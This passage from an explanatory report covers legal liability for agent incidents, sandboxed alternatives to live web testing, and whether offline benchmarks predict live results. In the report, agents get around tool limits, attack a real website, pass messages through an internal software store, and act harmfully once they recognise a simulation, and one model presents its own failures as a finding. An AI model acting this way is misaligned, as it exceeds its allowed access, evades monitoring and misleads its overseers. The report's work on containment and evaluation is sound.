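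It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the damage, because one company may train the model, another build the test and a third run it. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to fix things, but it doesn't settle who is legally liable to an injured company. The Los Angeles Times reported that California brought a case against OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Any laboratory would find it harder to call a similar incident unforeseeable after the disclosures of this summer and autumn.

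In Europe, the argument is about the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the law needs an update to cover risks from models still in testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption means the law doesn't apply to the laboratories' tests at all.

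But there is a good argument that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not apply, because the article expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. An agent that submits forms on a live website seems to be working in such conditions. A company could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and that the company never meant to run such a test. That reply is more convincing for Anthropic's misconfigured security tests than for a test that deliberately gives an agent web access. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months when it sent the false tip, though that incident took place in the United States.

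The question was still open in early December 2026. The European Commission had been in talks with both companies since July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of both, perhaps before the end of the month. If it opens them, it will probably have to take a position on the exemption. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web that European officials had learned of the OpenAI breach "from a corporate blog", an objection that doesn't depend on whether the exemption applies.

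### Substitutes for live access

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can report a broken street light through a city's website. If the test uses the real site, the city could send a repair crew to a lamp that works. Alternatives to the live site preserve different parts of the task.

| Substitute | What it still measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copies of pages | Whether the agent finds the right form and understands it | Any response to what the agent submits, and later changes to the site |
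| An imitation service | The agent's whole sequence of actions, including forms it should not have sent | Faults and odd cases that the builder did not think of |
| The real software on the evaluator's own server | Logins, permissions, error messages and changes to the database | Other users, current content and connected services such as payments or maps |
| Shadow mode on the real site | How the agent handles today's pages and what it would submit | Everything that follows the blocked submission |

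Saved copies, such as the fixed document collection in BrowseComp-Plus, work well for research tasks because reading rarely requires a site to respond. They are a poor choice for studying the October incidents, most of which involved doing something to a site or getting past its restrictions. An imitation service or a self-hosted site can record such actions without harming anyone. Hosting the real software takes more work, but it avoids the risk that an imitation is easier than the original or contains mistakes.

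Both can still mislead if the agent suspects that the site is fake. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The simulation therefore can't establish whether they would refrain on the real internet, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the percentages there.

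Shadow mode avoids this problem because it uses the real site, but the agent still sends requests to that site and must be prevented from submitting anything. Claude found ways around the limits of its web-reading tool, so an instruction or a restricted tool is not enough. The block belongs in the network, where the agent can't change it. The other substitutes need a sealed network too. Anthropic's security tests used fictional targets, but one fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, and Claude attacked that website.

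Much of the danger in the security tests came from combining live access with disabled safeguards, and few evaluation questions require both. Evaluators can usually measure what a model can do without its filters by giving it stored copies of the software it needs. They should still monitor the use of these copies, since OpenAI's agents exchanged their messages through an internal software store. Testing a finished product requires the real web at some point, but the product's safeguards can stay on. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Filters built to stop cyberattacks would probably do less to stop an agent from submitting a false tip through an ordinary web form. Live tests of form-filling should therefore start with sites whose owners have agreed to them and with submissions that the sites' staff can cancel.

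## Predicting live results from offline tests

Live trials take many sessions and can harm people who never agreed to take part, so companies try to predict the results of these trials from *offline* tests, meaning benchmarks, replays and simulations that don't reach real users. These predictions can be right in some respects but not others.

### Success rates, rankings and directions

Suppose two agents score 62% and 58% offline and then complete 41% and 37% of real requests. The offline scores overestimated the live success rates but ranked the agents correctly, so they would have been enough for a company that only had to choose between the two. Now suppose developers add a tool to one agent, and its offline score rises from 58% to 62% while its live success rate rises from 37% to 38%. The offline test correctly predicted an improvement but overstated its size.

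Different decisions require different predictions. A company that wants an agent to answer customers without supervision needs to know how often it will succeed. A buyer comparing two products needs to know which will perform better. A developer deciding whether to release an update needs to know whether it will improve results, and roughly by how much if it also makes the agent slower or more expensive.

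Agents' rankings are often right even when their measured success rates are wrong, because tasks that are harder for every agent by a similar amount don't change the order. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, scores rose by up to 12 points but the ranking barely changed. Rankings are not always this stable. GDPval is a public benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, extended it and lists five models' scores on both versions.

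| Model | Original GDPval | Extended version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |

Fable 5 moves from last to first, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2. The other four models scored within 1.5 points of each other on the original, so their order there meant little, but Fable 5's rise is harder to dismiss. Perhaps the other developers had trained their models on tasks closer to the public ones, or the original grading put Fable 5 at a disadvantage. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks need extending.

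A ranking can also stay the same while the success rates behind it are completely different. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, prove this for two actions that an agent could take to recover from a failure. Suppose the actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the evaluator tries each once. The chance that only the first succeeds is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that only the second succeeds is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Otherwise they tie. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 instead, the calculations are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the winners are distributed in exactly the same way. In general, the pairs

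(p₁, p₂) and (1 − p₂, 1 − p₁)

produce the same pattern of winners for any number of trials, because exchanging successes and failures in this way leaves the difference between the two counts unchanged. Someone who sees only which action won can't tell whether it works 90% or 20% of the time. The average success rate of the two actions is enough to settle the question.

The team also restored 12 points at which agents had failed command-line tasks. At each point, three GPT-5.6 models tried each of three recovery actions (retrying, checking the work, or handing over to a new agent) eight times. When one trial per action was used to find the best action for the model Luna, two separate sets of trials gave the same action or actions 85.4% of the time, but those actions succeeded in only 1.4% of further trials. The two sets agreed only when every action failed and therefore tied for best. More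 than half of the 864 trials went wrong because the model didn't follow the recovery protocol, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well these models recover. It does show why stable rankings should be reported with success rates, including when two harnesses rank models in the same order.

### The same system and similar tasks

The notation p(x; M, H, E, G, B), for the pass rate on task x with a given model, harness, environment, grader and budget, makes it easier to see what a prediction assumes. Let v(x) be the share of task x in the test and w(x) its share in live work. The offline score estimates the first of these sums, and the live success rate is the second:

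Σ v(x) p(x; M, H, E, G, B)

Σ w(x) p(x; M′, H′, E′, G′, B′)

The offline and live results are equal if every variable stands for the same thing in both and the mix of tasks matches. Otherwise, they are equal only if the differences cancel out. Predicting how candidates will rank is easier, because the differences only have to affect them about equally.

The model and harness often change between the test and the release. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Meta, a test of whether notes about the company's code help a coding agent. In a harness with few tools, the notes raised the success rate by 6.4 points. In a harness with about three times as many tools, they brought no benefit and could slightly lower the score, probably because the agent could already find the same information. A developer who tested the notes only in the simpler harness would have wrongly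 predicted an improvement in the better one. *EvoHarnessBench* found that adding tools can even make an agent fail tasks it used to solve.

The short tests that She and Lin designed also worked for other families of agents, and one day's results were enough to calibrate the tests. This suggests that questions that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for others. But the tests predicted only scores on the full benchmark, which are much easier to predict than what happens with users.

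Agents' success rates and ranking can both change if the mix of tasks in live use differs from the mix in the test. Suppose one agent solves 90% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, while another solves 80% and 70%. On a test with 80% short tasks, the first agent leads by 80% to 78%. If half of the live tasks are long, it trails by 65% to 75%. An evaluator who knows the live mix can correct for this by weighting the results by task type, but only if the test contains every type that matters. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on three benchmarks of office and freelance work to correlate with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

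Epoch AI tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted jobs such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The round had 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the items on a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee. The two models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

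In November, the successors of both models had roughly equal scores at the top of the index, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few tasks. If there were again 11, and the difference between the models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be about 7.5 points. Fable 5.2 would still probably have a real lead, but it could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. The change since October also suggests that a comparison of two models may not hold for the versions released a month later.

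Models can rank in the opposite order on other realistic tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the strongest models to matter most, whereas Epoch chose tasks its staff do every week. Both choices are reasonable, so a law firm and a research group could prefer different models, and neither could decide which to buy from an index that averages over many fields.

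### The same standard of success

Offline graders often give credit for work that an employer or customer wouldn't accept. In Epoch's test, the leading models' work met 65% of the rubric in October, but Hong and colleagues write that all of the same work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of its trials returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

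A calculation shows why the two standards can give such different results. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and the agent meets each one independently with probability q. The chance of meeting all ten is q¹⁰, which is about 1% when q is 0.65 and 60% when q is 0.95. Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern is similar. An agent's rubric score can rise a lot before anyone can use its work unchecked, and small improvements near the top of the scale can then make it meet every requirement much more often.

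Human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index apply a strict standard, judging whether an agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, which scored 78.6% on the original GDPval. The projects also differ from GDPval's tasks, so the strict standard explains only part of the gap. METR's study better separates the effect of the standard from that of the tasks, because project maintainers reviewed patches for the same tasks that the hidden tests had graded, and accepted far fewer than the tests did.

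A stricter standard may not change the ranking, for example if every agent loses about half of its successes. But the ranking can change when agents fail in different ways. METR, for instance, found better code quality in the later Claude models than in GPT-5. Evaluators can check for such differences by having people review a random sample of each agent's successes and failures.

### Users and agents that react differently

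In a coding task, a compiler gives the same error message in a test as it does in real use, so it is often safe to assume that the environment will react the same way in both. People's reactions are harder to reproduce. Customers haggled in Project Vend, for example, but couldn't in the original *Vending-Bench*. Whether a change to an agent improves or worsens its results may also depend on these reactions. A customer-service agent that asks more questions could score better with a patient simulated customer but worse with real customers who give up.

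The agent may also act differently when it can tell that it is in a test. In Anthropic's simulation of its security incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet than the simulation predicts, or worse if they mistake a real company for part of an exercise.

The description of a task could cause a similar problem. Suppose a model does worse on a coding task when the instructions present it as safety research than when they present it as ordinary product development. A score from one description would then not hold under the other, even if the model never suspected a test. The next version might behave differently, so the evaluator would have to check each version separately.

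An evaluator can look for such effects by giving the agent the same task in several forms, some that look like tests and some that look like ordinary work. If the results match, the agent probably isn't reacting to the signs the evaluator varied, though it may still notice others.

### Building tests from production sessions

Companies can make offline tasks more like live ones by taking them from their own records. Meta's REAP is an automatic pipeline that turns developers' requests to a coding assistant into benchmark tasks. It works in six steps:

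1. *Match a request with the resulting change.* Meta records which AI-written code developers keep. REAP selects changes that developers approved and merged, and that came from a single conversation.
2. *Remove unsuitable requests.* REAP drops automatic messages and any request that names the finished change, because the agent could look it up. A model then sorts the rest into 17 types and keeps those that tests can check, such as bug fixes.
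3. *Undo the change.* Meta keeps its code in one huge repository whose older tools expire, so REAP can't simply return to an old version. It removes the change from the current code instead, and drops the task if later edits get in the way.
4. *Find possible tests.* A Meta service lists tests that the changed files probably affect. REAP considers only those that passed when last run on the current code.
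5. *Keep the relevant tests.* An agent reads the change and the tests, and discards any test that has no real connection to the changed code.
6. *Check that the tests fail without the change.* REAP runs each test three times on the code from step 3. The first two runs only warm up the system. If the third fails, and the log shows no known fault in the infrastructure, the test becomes part of the benchmark.

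Two of the researchers checked the automatic judgements. Their judgements of whether a request was testable matched the model's in 87 of 100 cases, and each other's in 85 before discussion. Their judgements of whether tests were relevant matched the model's on 43 of 50 pairs. The last step looks weaker because it relies on a single run. A test that fails at random one time in 20 has a one in 20 chance of being included, and an agent could then pass it without fixing anything. Meta had this problem in an earlier version of the pipeline, where some tests passed even with an empty patch.

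The case study narrowed tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks, which make up a benchmark called Harvest. Many of its requests mention internal tools without explaining them, or ask the agent to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the code, which GitHub issues rarely do. Five models each attempted every task three times, and their solve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a percentage point of each other, so Jha and colleagues advise against using these scores to choose among them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower.

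Harvest is closer to Meta's work than SWE-bench is, but its filters leave out documentation, changes to a program's appearance, vague requests and long conversations. They also leave out every request that led to no merged change. The assistant probably failed at some of those requests, and the best reason to adopt a new model might be that it can handle them. Jha and colleagues say that the solve rates describe only the testable part of the work, which is probably cleaner and better specified than the rest. They don't compare the scores with live results, so Harvest makes it more plausible that test tasks resemble live ones but doesn't show that its solve rates or rankings carry over to live use.

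Cursor builds its internal benchmark, CursorBench, in a similar way. A tool traces merged code back to the request that produced it, and the request is paired with the final code to make a task. Many tasks come from Cursor's own engineers and private code, so the answers are less likely to be in the models' training data. The task descriptions are short and often ambiguous. Cursor uses agents as graders because many different solutions could be acceptable. It replaces tasks every few months. By the third version, the typical task involved about twice as many lines and files as in the first.

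Jain writes that rankings on CursorBench match Cursor's live measures of quality more closely than rankings on public benchmarks do. This is plausible given where the tasks come from, though Cursor's engineers may not use the agent as its customers do. The claim comes from Cursor, which sells the product and its own models and so has an interest in which benchmark people trust. The article gives no correlation, number of models or margin of error. Outsiders could judge the claim if they had a list of models with their offline scores and live results, including models on which the two disagreed.

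### Fixing the prediction before the live experiment

An evaluator can test whether offline scores predict live results by recording predictions before running the live experiments. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for a conversational assistant at Meta. The goal was to predict whether a new model or prompt would raise or lower *engagement*, how much people use the assistant, over seven days of an A/B test.

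Each version answered the same 4,832 stored conversations, which stopped at a chosen message from the user. A classifier trained on past sessions then rated each answer by how likely the user would be to return within six hours. The difference between a new version's average rating and the existing version's is the raw score. A formula converts this into a predicted change in engagement:

predicted change = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)

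The z's are four facts known before the experiment, including the raw score and whether the new model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The factor d adjusts for the experiment's length. The researchers estimated the weights β from earlier experiments, then fixed the formula and applied it to later ones.

They also calculated an interval for each prediction by resampling the conversations. If the whole interval was above or below zero, the formula made a call, and otherwise it abstained. If C is the number of correct calls, P the number of calls and O the number of comparisons with a clear live effect, the main measure of accuracy is

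F1 = 2C / (P + O)

The final group consisted of 113 comparisons from eight experiments not used to build the formula. The formula made 75 predictions, 58 of them correct, and there were 68 clear live effects, so its F1 was 81.1%. The raw score had an F1 of 34.3%.

| Comparisons | Number | F1, raw score | Calls in the wrong direction, raw score | F1, formula | Calls in the wrong direction, formula |
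|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 31 | 81.1% | 0 |
| Models from different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 31 | 97.1% | 0 |
| Models from the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 0 | 66.7% | 0 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from comparisons between tiers, where the raw score nearly always pointed the wrong way and the tier label corrected it. In an earlier group of 90 comparisons, the tier label alone had an F1 of 97.8%, higher than the full formula's 77.2%, because it abstained whenever the tiers were equal. Meta mainly uses the formula to choose between training checkpoints of a model and between prompts, and these comparisons are mostly within one tier. Within a tier, the gain was 3.7 points, with a range from 0 to 11.1 when the researchers resampled the experiments. The headline figures therefore overstate how much the formula helps in everyday use.

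Within a tier, the formula made 42 calls. The live result clearly agreed with 25 of them and was unclear for the other 17. It is encouraging that no call was clearly wrong, but 25 cases are few. By the calculation used for canary releases, 25 cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to about 11%. The true limit is higher, because comparisons in the same experiment often share a control group. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that, although the predictions were made before the live results were known, they chose the analysis, including the split by tier, afterwards.

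Engagement is a doubtful measure of success. A user may return within six hours because the answer was useful or because it was wrong. The study therefore shows how to check an offline prediction, but not that offline tests can predict whether an assistant completes its tasks. Testing that would require repeating the study with a live measure of completed work.

The researchers also varied how many turns a simulated user continued each conversation. In 130 comparisons, three simulated turns raised the F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%. With eight turns, it was only 76.2%, perhaps because the simulated conversation had drifted too far from what a real user would write. (These figures use a more lenient scoring rule than the table.) However, the researchers chose the best number of turns using the same data on which they measured the gain. In a broader set of 218 comparisons, three turns raised the F1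 by only 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. A few simulated replies may help, but this is not yet well established.

Model judges can also partly predict live results. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a judge scored strategies for product experiments, and its overall scores correlated with the live outcomes at 0.668. If both measures followed a bell curve, a strategy scored two standard deviations above average offline would have a 96% chance of being above average live, while one scored half a standard deviation above average would have a 67% chance. A judge of this quality could be useful for choosing which strategies to try first, but it would often rank two similar strategies in the wrong order.

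### How far a claim can go

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run online services and grades evidence by the setting it comes from.

| Grade | Setting | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Design only | The idea is feasible on paper |
| E1 | Benchmark | Comparative accuracy on prepared cases |
| E2 | Past production incidents, examined offline | Performance on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
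| E3 | User study, shadow mode or deployment | People use the system |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in production | The system improves outcomes |

The grades imply that a claim about an agent should go no further than the most realistic setting in which the agent has been tested. This also applies to parts of a system. If a company uses an agent's data collector in production but has tested the agent's diagnoses only offline, there is only offline evidence for the diagnoses. Of 22 systems in the survey, 14 gave advice, six could investigate on their own and two could make changes. The evidence for one of those two came from a user study, and the evidence for the other came from interactive test environments. Neither had a controlled comparison in production.

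The rule is a sensible default. Following it would have kept anyone from taking a 65% rubric score as a sign that Epoch could hand over its work, or a Harvest score as the share of developers' requests that an agent can handle. It is most useful when a company decides what an agent may do without supervision, because mistakes there affect other people.

But realism alone isn't enough to support a claim. Project Vend was more realistic than any simulated shop, but it was a single shop with no comparison group, so it couldn't show which model runs a business better. A benchmark with 500 tasks and several runs is stronger evidence for a narrow comparison between two models. Live evidence also goes out of date, as Cursor's test of semantic search did within a year. The rule therefore sets an upper limit on a claim, and the evaluator still has to check whether the trial was large enough, recent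 enough and properly controlled.

Failures in offline tests are usually better grounds for caution than successes are for confidence. An agent that deletes a database in a sandbox has shown that it can make that mistake, and a company would be right to hold it back without trying it on real data. However, an agent that detects it is in a simulation may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere.

Calibration is a more important exception. After enough experiments like Meta's, the evaluator has live evidence about the prediction method, even though nobody has tried the next candidate live. The evaluator can then reasonably claim that the candidate will probably do better, with an error rate taken from earlier predictions. This works only for candidates and live measures like those in the earlier experiments. Meta's results support a prediction about engagement when the models come from different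 tiers. They give much less support when two prompts use the same model, and none for a claim about safety.

The record must also stay representative. If a company gives live trials only to candidates with high offline scores, it never learns how many good ones it rejected. Li and colleagues face this problem because they could check the formula only on experiments that Meta had chosen to run. Developers who repeatedly select for a high score will also tend to find versions that the classifier overrates, so the formula can become less accurate. A company can guard against both problems by running live trials on a few randomly chosen candidates, including some with low scores, as long as they are safe enough to try. It should record each prediction before the trial and rely on the formula less when the errors grow.
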